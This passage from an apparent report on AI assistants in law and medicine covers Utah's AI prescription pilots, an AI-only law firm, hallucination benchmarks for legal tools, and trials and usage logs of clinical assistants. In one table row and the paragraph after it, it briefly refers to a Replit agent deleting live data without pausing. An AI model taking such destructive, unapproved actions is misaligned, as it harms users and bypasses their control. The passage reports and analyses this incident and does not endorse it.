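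Access to patients' medical records could reveal some of these omissions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that access, and compared Doctronic's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, because a doctor renewing a stranger's prescription may not have the patient's full record either. But a gap in the software's questions affects more people than one doctor renewing one prescription with little information, because it affects everyone with the same problem.

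The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious incidents. Doctronic analyzed the cases in which its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state considers harm to typical users unlikely. The page also says there is no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most of the measurements belong to later phases.

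The waiver leaves liability partly unsettled. Utah will not take licensing action against Doctronic for approved renewals, but injured patients keep whatever legal claims they have. Doctronic must also protect the state from claims over the company's work. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor, but no court has yet decided what that standard means for software.

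Each renewal also needs a named prescriber. The agreement protects a clinician from certain licensing penalties if her only role is to lend her name and she never deals with the patient. An earlier section argued that a signature at least identifies a person who must answer for the work. This signature provides much less accountability because the state has waived those penalties. Responsibility passes to the company, which is reasonable only if the company can pay and a patient can find out that it made the decision.

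The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after the fact and, according to Fierce Healthcare, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had added many guardrails and would involve the board more in future. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

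Utah has since extended the approach to new prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began prescribing eight topical acne treatments. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 weekly, and then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

August AI, another company in the new round, will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI's software will also screen for gaps in treatment and for suicidal patients. The company needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. This is a stronger arrangement than a fixed number of patients, because the state can look at the errors before deciding. Stevens (2026), in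 *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that outside evaluators will take part in the new programme.

### An AI law firm whose clients approve each step

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Clients upload invoices and contracts, and the software writes letters, prepares court documents and guides them through the small claims process.

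Garfield is less autonomous than it sounds, because the client or her representative authorises each step, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access*. The SRA also required that the software not propose case law, because it might hallucinate, which rules out the error the lawyers made in *Mata* and *Farris*. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, and the firm must carry professional insurance. Its founder, Phillip Young, said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that authorisation took eight months.

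The client's approval is useful, but it does not replace a lawyer's. She can catch factual errors because she knows whether the invoice is hers, whether the customer has paid part of it and whether she wants to sue. She probably does not know whether the claim form gives the correct legal basis for interest, so Garfield still depends on its solicitors and software for legal accuracy. Some clients are law firms that use Garfield to handle more small claims, and their lawyers could check both the facts and the law.

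Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action and £50 for the claim documents. A solicitor would struggle to do the work at these prices, and a claimant who wins in the small claims court usually cannot recover her lawyer's fees from the other side. Without Garfield, a claimant with an unpaid £900 invoice might have to write the claim herself or give up.

By mid-2026, clients had started more than 600 claims through Garfield, according to the company's own figures in an article by the law firm Slaughter and May. In Garfield's first reported court victory, a freelancer recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business. The software prepared her letters and court documents and helped her respond to a counterclaim, but the Law Gazette reports that Garfield instructed a human barrister, Dominic Li, shortly before the three-hour hearing. The documents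 were good enough to support a successful claim, but one publicised victory among more than 600 claims is not enough to show whether Garfield's clients win more often than claimants who represent themselves.

### What a person could have caught, and when

These cases differ in whether anyone had a real chance to stop the error, and in whether that person knew enough to recognise it.

| Case | Who could catch the error | When | What would reveal it |
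|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* brief | The lawyer who filed it | Before filing | Opening the cited cases |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte's reviewers | Before delivery | Looking up the references |
| Replit deletion | The user, if the agent had paused | Before the command ran | Knowing that it would affect live data |
| Eye screening that misses disease | A specialist | Often not until a later examination | A second reading of the photographs |
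| Unsafe Utah renewal in the second phase | The pharmacist, the patient or a reviewing doctor | Before or after the patient takes the drug | Facts that the software may not have collected |
| Error in a Garfield claim | The client for the facts, a solicitor for the law | Before the next step | The client's records or legal knowledge |

The false citations were the easiest errors to catch. Howe had the time and training to catch them, and he could open the cited cases through the company that supplied the AI. Another approval step would have added little, since he already had to approve the brief by filing it. Making the check harder to skip would help more, for example by requiring a copy of each cited page before the brief is filed. The Sixth Circuit demanded copies of Howe's authorities only after it had found the errors.

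Replit's user needed a technical limit more than another approval prompt. The same may be true of a company whose payment agent can change a supplier's bank details as well as pay invoices. An employee who sees a familiar supplier's name and a plausible amount could approve the payment without noticing the new account number. Her inattention would be much less dangerous if the agent could not change bank details.

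The authorised services rely less on case-by-case review and more on restricting the work. Eye screening covers one disease, Doctronic renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, and Garfield avoids case law and large claims. These restrictions reduce the number of ways the software can fail and the damage from each failure. They also make testing easier, because a regulator can compare hundreds of similar cases, which isn't possible for a lawyer's agent that handles whatever motion comes in.

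The services' records are a poor basis for predicting how general agents would perform, because regulators and companies chose tasks that looked suitable for automation. A company has little reason to volunteer its hardest work for a public trial. The court cases have the opposite bias, since they come to light because something went wrong. Comparing Utah's lack of serious incidents with Charlotin's 2,184 decisions is therefore almost no help in judging whether AI is safer in medicine than in law.

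The right comparison also depends on what people would do without the service. Howe's client already had a lawyer, so an unchecked draft made his representation worse. A patient who would otherwise miss her eye examination, or a freelancer who would otherwise abandon a debt, may be better off with an imperfect system that nobody checks closely. But this argument is weaker when the service attracts people who already had good care. If a patient stops seeing the doctor who monitors her blood thinner because renewing it online costs $4, she may miss an examination that would have found a problem the software's questions didn't cover.

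## Trials of grounded research assistants

Court records show what can happen when nobody catches an assistant's error, but not how often assistants make errors. Researchers measure that by asking a tool questions and checking every answer. They also run trials in which some people do a task with the tool and others do it without. These trials are closer to practice because a professional may correct the tool's mistakes or add her own.

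### Legal research tools in 2024

The best-known test of commercial legal tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), responded to the vendors' advertising. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero. The study put 202 legal questions to three products from the two companies and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval.

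Of these questions, 80 covered general research, such as what a court had held, and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them.

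An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement or cited a source for something the source did not support. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no authority for a correct statement. The standard is strict, but a lawyer who copies one false sentence into a brief has a problem even if the rest of the answer is good.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
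|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Just over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 42% | 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Just over 17% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI did so partly because it did not completely answer most questions, and its direct answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for false statements and take a lawyer longer to check.

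Thomson Reuters turned down several requests for access to Westlaw's main AI tool, so Magesh and colleagues first tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's own practice articles rather than case law. Critics called the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, the researchers published an update on 30 May 2024 that included Westlaw's main tool, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

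These figures are dated. The researchers tested the products between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after they had finished testing the first. *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*, a commentary on beSpacific, advises reading the study with caution in 2026 for this reason. The researchers also included questions they expected to be difficult for the tools, so even in 2024 a lawyer with routine questions might have seen fewer errors. But the same commentary notes that the lawyer in *Farris* apparently used CoCounsel after August 2025, so newer legal products can still misstate a real case.

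### A newer test on Canadian law

Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) used 532 questions about Canadian law in *CanLegalRAGBench*. They had a model write the questions from real court decisions, in the style of both lawyers and members of the public, and hired law students and a paralegal to write reference answers. They built their own assistants from standard search components and language models instead of testing commercial products.

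Between 8% and 29% of the claims in the assistants' answers had no support in the documents the software had retrieved. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 17% to 33% from 2024, because the earlier test counted answers rather than claims. If an answer makes ten claims, and each has an independent 8% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks support is about 57%. However, an unsupported claim may still be true. When the researchers examined unsupported claims by hand, they attributed about 40% of them to hallucination or misapplied law.

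The test also measured the search step separately. The strongest set-up had only 588 decisions to search, and its first ten results included on average 46% of the decisions in the reference list. The researchers point out that this figure understates how useful the search was, because different decisions can support an equally sound answer. But some results were plainly useless. One person asked about a former partner who kept entering the house even after the police had come, and two of the systems returned a decision about police officers who had entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both situations involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but they raise different problems.

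### OpenEvidence and the missing diagnosis

Many doctors use OpenEvidence, an assistant that uses the medical literature to answer clinical questions and cites its references. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), 11 clinicians in six countries asked it ten standard questions in June and July 2025. Each question included the clinician's institution and country. The clinicians rated only answers within their own specialty, which produced 80 ratings.

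The study's own authors rated the answers, and they judged about 88% to be completely or almost entirely accurate. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they were assessing their own work and the 80 ratings covered answers to only ten questions, which amounts to far fewer than 80 separate tests. A lower share, 73%, received one of the top two ratings for comprehensiveness.

The most important error was that OpenEvidence did not list malaria among the possible causes when asked about a child with a fever in Kenya. A rater could mark such an answer as accurate because every sentence in it might be true, but a doctor who relied on it could miss a disease that kills children. The references came overwhelmingly from the United States, and none came from the Global South, even though the questions named the country. American clinicians also gave better ratings for agreement with treatment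 guidelines, but only three took part.

Studies disagree on whether doctors would do better with a general-purpose model than with OpenEvidence. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which leading general models beat OpenEvidence at every stage, and another that rated OpenEvidence's answers more accurate and easier to verify. Both used American questions, so a clinic in Nairobi could not rely on either to choose a tool. The clinic could learn more by having a specialist grade both tools' answers to 50 questions its own doctors have recently asked.

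### What grounding fixes and what it leaves

Grounding works best at preventing invented sources. If an assistant may cite only documents in its collection, software can check that each citation leads to a real one. LexisNexis's promise concerned the links, so it was defensible in this narrow sense. But a link to a real document does not guarantee that the sentence citing it is accurate. Westlaw's tool, for example, described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

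| Error | Example | How a user could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The fake decisions in *Mata* | Try to open the source |
| Wrong source | Lexis+ AI relied on *Arturo D.*, a California decision that a later one had overturned | Check the source's date, court and later history |
| Misread source | Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers* | Read the decision |
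| Missing authority | OpenEvidence left out malaria | Know that it belongs there, or search separately |

Assistants cite wrong sources mainly because of errors in the search. Retrieval software looks for passages that resemble the question, but whether a decision is binding depends on which court made it, when, and whether another court has since overruled it. An overruled decision may resemble the question more closely than any other because it addressed that exact point.

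A retrieved source can also resemble the query only superficially. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke* with a working link, but the answer was nonsense because a different judge had decided that real case. The researchers suspect that the search matched the fictional judge's first name to the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther, in an order that used the word "judge" nine times.

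The model can misread even the right document. A judgment describes the facts, each side's arguments and the lower courts' decisions before it reaches its own conclusion, and the tools sometimes confused these parts. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid, citing the decision in which the state's Supreme Court struck it down. A lawyer who searched that decision for the law would find it there, and might stop reading before the holding.

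Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, which is true for a lawyer who checks her citations quickly. The type of error makes no difference if she never opens them, and a misread case wastes some of her time but does little harm if she reads every decision in full.

Reading an answer carefully does not reveal a missing authority, because nothing in the answer points to it. To notice the gap, a user has to know the subject well or repeat the search by other means. In Zhao and colleagues' test, results improved, though not consistently, when the software searched several times and used its draft answer to look for more documents.

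### Law students with and without AI

An assistant with these faults may still improve its user's work. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested this in a randomised trial with about 130 upper-level law students and six legal tasks, including drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The students worked with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. An early reasoning model, o1-preview works through a problem before answering. It had no legal database in the trial.

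Students with either tool produced better work than students without AI, and their productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Earlier research on GPT-4 had found that lawyers worked faster with it but had not found a comparable improvement in quality. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave slightly different productivity figures, for each tool separately.

| Tool | Productivity gain in the earlier version | Quality | Hallucinations |
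|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | About 38% to 115% | Better than without AI | About as many as without AI |
| o1-preview | 34% to 140% | Better than without AI, with deeper analysis | Some |

If quality stays the same, the percentage of time saved is smaller than the percentage gain in productivity. A 50% gain cuts the time a task takes by a third, and a 130% gain cuts it by a little more than half.

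The hallucination results favour grounding, but they do not isolate its effect, because Vincent AI and o1-preview differed in more than retrieval. A fairer test would give both groups the same model and connect only one group's model to a legal database. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could bring larger gains than either alone, but their trial did not include a combined tool. Both tools they tested date from 2024.

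The result for Vincent AI does not necessarily contradict the test in which legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, because the two studies used different tools and questions and graded different things. Magesh and colleagues graded everything the tools wrote, whereas Schwarcz and colleagues graded the work students handed in after they had a chance to discard or correct the tool's output. A tool can produce many false statements without harming the final work if its users remove them. The trial's reassuring result would therefore not apply to an agent that files a brief without review.

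Students are also an imperfect substitute for practising lawyers. An experienced litigator can draft a persuasive letter quickly without help, so AI might save her less time. She might catch more of its errors because she knows the leading cases, or fewer because she has a hearing in an hour and her work isn't being graded. Finding out which effect is larger would require a trial with practising lawyers on work like their own.

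### Clinicians searching patient records

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Scout, Duke's chart-search tool, with 20 clinical staff from seven specialties. The participants were seven senior physicians, three trainees, three physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and seven nurses or other staff such as transplant coordinators. The trial ran from September to December 2025.

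In each specialty, a senior physician designed a task, such as preparing a cancer case for a panel of specialists to discuss, and chose ten patients' charts. Every participant did the task for five patients with Scout and five with only the ordinary record system, and which they used first was random. Because each participant worked both ways, a few unusually fast doctors could not make Scout look better than it was.

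Tasks took 9.67 minutes on average without Scout and 6.03 minutes with it, a reduction of 37.6% (ratio 0.624; 95% confidence interval 0.565 to 0.689). This would be a productivity gain of about 60% by the measure used in the law students' trial, assuming equal quality. The time with Scout included writing the request, waiting for the answer, and verifying the work, which participants were instructed to do. If they checked less thoroughly than they would for a real patient, the saving in practice is smaller.

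The physician who designed each task then graded the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which came from Scout. The aim was to show noninferiority, meaning that work done with Scout was at most half a point worse, a margin fixed in advance.

| Measure | Average difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
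| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

Scout passed on all three measures. The improvement in completeness is plausible because software can search every note in a long record, while a busy doctor reads only some of them. However, the researchers had not planned to test for superiority.

However, an average can hide a rare but serious error. If one result in 40 fell from 8 to 0 because of a dangerous mistake and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin. The trial produced 100 results with Scout. Even if none had contained a dangerous error, this would show only that the rate is probably below about 3%, by the rule for audits in the second section. That may be acceptable for a summary that a doctor will check, but not for an agent that changes prescriptions by itself.

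Participants found the work less demanding with Scout but rated their own performance 4.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. The graders, however, found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. Some doubt may be useful if it makes a doctor open the citations.

#### The 187 claims

A manual review of 187 claims from only five of Scout's outputs found no fabricated content, as reports on Scout often mention, but it also found six unsupported claims. Two of the six were true and merely lacked a proper citation. In the others, Scout used the wrong source or misread one, either relying on an old finding that a newer note contradicted or putting symptoms in the wrong category. The outputs averaged about 37 claims each, so a doctor reading one would meet roughly one unsupported claim.

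The review also tested whether software could do some of the checking. GPT-4.1 compared each of the 187 claims with the patient's record and flagged 17 as unsupported. It was wrong about 11 of these, but it caught all six that the human reviewers judged unsupported. A hospital could therefore use such a check to have a person read the flagged claims first. But the review covered only five outputs, so GPT-4.1 could easily have caught all six by luck. Even with a one-in-four chance of missing each unsupported claim, it would have caught all six about 18% of the time.

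#### Faults that appeared after the trial

Yeh and colleagues describe two faults that Duke found in the months after the trial. In April 2026, clinicians testing Scout on hospital discharge summaries noticed that it sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could see the mistakes. No wrong dose had entered a patient's record. Duke now has Scout copy the medication wording exactly and forbids it to calculate doses.

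In May, Duke found that Scout's evidence retrieval could, in rare cases, fail partway through a task, after the software had checked that there was evidence. Scout could then have written an answer without supporting evidence. Duke moved the check to just before the final answer. When retrieval fails, an assistant is no longer grounded, and users may not notice.

Duke fixed both faults before or soon after it opened Scout to thousands of clinicians in July 2026. Grading 100 results in the trial had not led anyone to restrict dose calculations, probably because the trial's tasks seldom required them. A hospital that approves an assistant for one task therefore has little evidence about the assistant's errors on another, even with the same software and records.

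The tasks were also designed to be short, taking about 5 to 15 minutes each. Gao and colleagues expect Scout to save more time on longer work, such as filling in large registry forms. It would probably save more search time, but longer outputs also contain more claims to verify, and the trial did not measure the net effect. A single grader assessed each specialty, and Duke both built and tested the tool, so an independent trial at another hospital would provide stronger evidence than a larger one at Duke.

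### From better answers to better outcomes

These trials did not measure whether clients won their cases or patients got well. The law students had no clients, and the Scout trial graded documents rather than following patients. A more complete chart summary could help a patient by mentioning an allergy her doctor would otherwise have missed, but it could also make no difference if the doctor would have asked about allergies anyway.

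Medicine offers better ways than law to measure how an AI assistant affects results. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI assistance using laboratory tests and physicians at the clinic. A physician who sees the patient can notice an unrecorded symptom, and a laboratory test can contradict a diagnosis that looks convincing on paper. Scout's graders had only the record and the participants' work. Law has no equivalent of a blood test, and the side with the better argument can lose, so researchers would need many similar cases to detect an assistant's effect.

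The effect on patients may also depend on whether the clinician or the AI makes the first judgment. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, has tried a system in which the AI checks the clinician's decisions. If the AI misses a mistake, the patient is usually no worse off than without the AI. It can still do harm by leading a clinician to change a correct decision, or by raising so many false alarms that the clinician stops reading them.

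A lawyer could work in the same order, doing her own research first and then asking the assistant what she had missed. Checking citations cannot reveal missing authorities, but this order would help because she and the software would be less likely to overlook the same decision. But it would also use up much of the time the trials found an assistant could save, so it makes more sense for an appeal brief than for a routine letter.

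## Usage logs and surveys: how professionals use grounded research assistants

The law students and clinicians in these trials knew that someone would grade their work, and the Scout researchers told clinicians to verify the assistant's answers. In everyday practice, professionals decide for themselves what to ask an assistant and how carefully to check its answers. Usage logs record requests and clicks, so they give detailed information about what people ask but much less about how they check the answers. Surveys only partly make up for this, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

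### What researchers ask Asta to do

Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant for scientists, has two tools. Paper Finder returns a ranked list of papers, each with a short note on why it is relevant. ScholarQA answers a question with a multi-section report, and clicking a citation opens a card with the supporting passage. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, released 258,935 queries and 432,059 interactions from February to August 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data.

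The average query was about 37 words long in ScholarQA and 17 in Paper Finder, compared with 5 in Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine. A few very long queries raise these averages, because some users paste in whole paragraphs of a draft and then ask about them. Short keyword queries were still the most common kind in both tools, and even experienced users kept writing them.

A language model labelled a sample of 30,000 queries by purpose. Users explored a broad topic in about half of the ScholarQA queries and asked for an explanation of a concept in 28%. They asked the tool to draft academic text in 6.2% and asked about gaps or limitations in existing research in 5.2%. These shares overlap because a query could have several labels.

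Drafting made up a small share of requests, but some of those requests were ambitious. One user wanted a full methods section suitable for submission to a peer-reviewed journal. A methods section describes what the researchers did in their own study, which the model cannot retrieve from published papers. Unless the user provides those facts, the model has to leave them out or invent them.

About 50.5% of ScholarQA users and 42.1% of Paper Finder users went back to an earlier report, typically four to six hours later. This makes a report more like a reference work than a page of search results, and gives an unnoticed error more chances to spread. A user who returns to a report may not remember which citations she has checked.

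Only 10% of first-time users who encountered an error message or similar breakdown returned to the tools, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked. A false statement in a fluent report causes no visible failure, so a provider that tracks only whether users return could take much longer to notice hallucinations than crashes.

### What a click on a citation reveals

ScholarQA users clicked on inline evidence at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first. Haddad and colleagues take this to mean that users learn to verify claims. The increase is relative, so if users opened evidence in 10 of every 100 reports at first, they would open it in about 13 by the fourth query. Some of the rise may come from users who don't click dropping out, because people who click on something during their first visit are more likely to return.

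In Paper Finder, clicks through to papers fell by 24% over the same period. The researchers suggest that experienced users get enough information from the list itself. That is harmless if they are deciding which papers to read, but riskier if they are citing papers based on a one-line note.

ScholarQA users clicked through to at least one cited paper in only 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. This pattern fits better with Haddad and colleagues' use of clicks as a sign of user satisfaction than with the idea that people click mainly to check doubtful claims. If they did, they should have clicked more often in the weaker reports.

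Clicks can overstate checking, because a user may open a paper out of curiosity, or open one citation and ignore thirty others. They can also understate it, because a specialist may already know the paper, and someone who reads the passage on the evidence card has done some checking without opening the paper. But the system that wrote the claim also chose that passage, so the card may leave out a qualification that appears later in the paper.

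Session length is another rough indication of how much users check. The median ScholarQA session lasted eight minutes, and a report took about two minutes to generate. That leaves about six minutes, which is enough to read a report and open a few citations but not to read the papers behind it, although users may do that later or elsewhere. To find out whether people catch errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, so the next section covers experiments.

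### Scout in everyday hospital use

Scout's logs cover work with more immediate consequences. Yeh and colleagues analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave Scout between September 2025 and August 2026. Direct patient care accounted for 92.5% of the tasks.

| What users asked for | Typical product | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise or synthesise | A patient's history or a timeline | 40.4% |
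| Retrieve | A test result or a date | 15.9% |
| Draft or transform | A clinical note or a letter | 15.7% |
| Evaluate or derive | A risk score, a cancer stage or a recommendation | 14.7% |
| Extract or structure | A completed form or checklist | 10.9% |
| Unclear | | 2.5% |

About half of the tasks senior physicians gave Scout were summaries, while 43% of nurses' tasks were evaluations. The 148 nurses had joined through the trial and the pilot, so they may not be typical of nurses at Duke.

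The model sorted these tasks using only the users' instructions, without the patient's record or Scout's answer. The shares therefore show what clinicians asked for, not whether Scout's answers were correct or how clinicians used them. The study also doesn't report how often clinicians opened the citations. If one answer in 50 had contained an unsupported claim, clinicians would have received about 1,600 such answers in 11 months, and patients' safety would have depended on how many of them clinicians noticed.

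Yeh and colleagues ranked users by how many tasks they ran on the days they used Scout, and found that the top fifth ran 59% of all tasks, about 90 each compared with 16 for everyone else. Heavy users see more of Scout's mistakes and may learn to recognise them, but they may also see so many good answers that they stop checking, as Bainbridge predicted for operators of reliable machines. A hospital could find out which is happening by auditing a sample of heavy users' work, since these relatively few people run most of the tasks.

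About 60% of users came back in the month after they first used Scout, 47.5% were active in the third month, and 45.9% in the sixth. One task was enough to count as active. The later figures are based on fewer groups of users, and none of them covers the 1,768 people who started after Duke opened Scout across the health system in July 2026. Many of the earlier users had already worked with the team that built it, so they were probably more enthusiastic than the average doctor.

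In a survey of 100 early users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient, while the trial measured savings of less than four minutes per task. Real charts may take longer than the trial's tasks, which its designers kept short, but people may also overestimate how much time a tool they like saves them.

Another, less obvious risk is that a search may not go back far enough. In the logs, searching a patient's entire record had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days, so Duke replaced the one-click option for a full search with a two-year window. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand. But if a patient had a bad reaction to an anaesthetic eight years ago and the doctor accepts the two-year window, Scout's summary could leave out the most important fact even if every sentence in it is accurate and properly cited.

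### Other hospitals' assistants

ChatEHR, Stanford Medicine's counterpart to Scout, has grown similarly. In June 2025, citations to the medical record were still in development (Armitage, 2025), so early users had to find the source of a statement themselves. According to Stanford's Shah Lab, 1,075 people completed the training in the first three months and held over 23,000 sessions. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions.

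That is about 44 sessions per user, compared with 31 tasks per user for Scout. A session may contain several questions, while a Scout task is a single request, so the difference doesn't mean that Stanford's doctors rely more on AI. The Stanford figures do make it unlikely that demand for a tool like Scout is peculiar to Duke. A smaller pilot in Belgium supports this. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 28 physicians had an assistant inside their hospital's record system for a month, and 64% used it daily, mostly to summarise, find information and draft notes.

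People seem to use a tool for whatever it is best suited to. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* examined a general chatbot at an academic medical centre from December 2023 to May 2024. Staff used it most for professional writing, which made up 23.9% of interactions, and only 12.5% were about improving their medical knowledge. Scout could search the chart, and its users mostly asked for summaries of it. The general chatbot also ran on much older models, which may have discouraged doctors from asking it medical questions.

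*Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* found that a third of the 2,149 children's hospital employees who requested access to a general chatbot never logged in. The top fifth of users accounted for 69.4% of the tokens. Because use was so uneven, an average per employee would describe few of the staff.

### Why doctors trust OpenEvidence

Scout and ChatEHR came from the hospitals, but many doctors choose their own assistant. In August 2025, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed all 70 clinicians who care for inpatients in one department of a large American teaching hospital (*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, 2026). The hospital neither endorsed nor blocked AI tools. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work. OpenEvidence was the main tool for 28 of them, and ChatGPT for four.

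Two-thirds is probably an overestimate, since people who don't use AI have less reason to answer a survey about it. If none of the 16 people who did not reply used AI, the share would be 51%.

Of the 36 users, 32 asked AI miscellaneous clinical questions, such as about a drug's rare side effects, 31 used it to list possible diagnoses, and 31 used it to consider tests or treatments. According to the survey's abstract, most respondents used AI for under 25% of encounters across all tasks, but in the detailed results, 20 of the 36 used it more often than that for miscellaneous questions. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the survey did not specify whether they referred to all patients or only those for whom the task was relevant. A doctor who consults AI about every difficult diagnosis could truthfully answer "rarely" if most of her patients have obvious diagnoses.

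*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) offers some insight into why doctors like OpenEvidence. The researchers held three focus groups with 19 people from the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Participants described consulting the tool as they would an informed colleague. They trusted it because it cites its sources and because they believed it does not hallucinate the way ChatGPT does. The group on how people use AI had only three members, two of them clinicians, so the study cannot show how common this trust is.

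The first reason is sound only for a doctor who opens the sources, and the second leaves out the errors that remain even with retrieval. One of the clinicians was more careful and first tested OpenEvidence with her own questions to learn which kinds she could trust it with. This is sensible, but she can grade the tool only on questions she can already answer, and she will rely on it most when she doesn't know the answer.

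Repeating a question is not a dependable check either. For their review *OpenEvidence*, University of Toronto librarians Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) asked the tool for an in-depth report on cervical screening in April 2026 and again in May. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. New research might explain some of the difference, but a colleague who repeats a search to verify an answer may be looking at different evidence.

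Studies by companies that sell these tools need to be read with particular care. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that Synduct ran of its own assistant in Portugal. The 29 doctors and medical students gave it an average of 4.27 out of 5 for saving time. Its net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiastic users minus the percentage of critical ones, was 81, but only 16 participants answered that question. If the 13 others were neutral, the score would fall to 45, and if they were all critical, it would fall to zero. The pilot had no comparison group and did not verify the assistant's answers, so although it shows that some doctors liked the assistant, it doesn't show whether they were right to rely on it.

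### Citing papers without reading them

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about their citation habits and received 94 valid responses. Of the 75 respondents who said they used AI tools, 13 (17%) said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them.

With so few respondents, the share among similar researchers could plausibly be between about 10% and 27%. The true figure may well be higher, because people are reluctant to admit careless work. The question also covered AI tools in general, including chatbots that invent references, and the answers don't show how many unread papers each person cited.

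With a grounded assistant, cited papers would be much more likely to exist, but the assistant might also encourage authors to cite papers they haven't read, because a real paper that doesn't support the claim is less likely to embarrass them than an invented one. Perhaps few people check citations before publication, since 23 of the 30 respondents who reviewed papers for journals or conferences did not check references thoroughly.

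The habit predates AI. In the same survey, 39 of the 94 respondents copied reference entries into their papers without checking them, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that authors took many citations from other papers' reference lists. An assistant reduces the time it takes to find a plausible source, but not the time it takes to read it.

### Search engine, drafter or adviser

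Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, calls it a search engine, but Martyniuk and McNeil note that it also drafts patient handouts and administrative paperwork. Most of the hospitalists who used AI consulted it about diagnoses and treatments, which is closer to seeking advice than to searching. Asta's users mostly searched and asked for explanations, while Scout's users did some of all these things.

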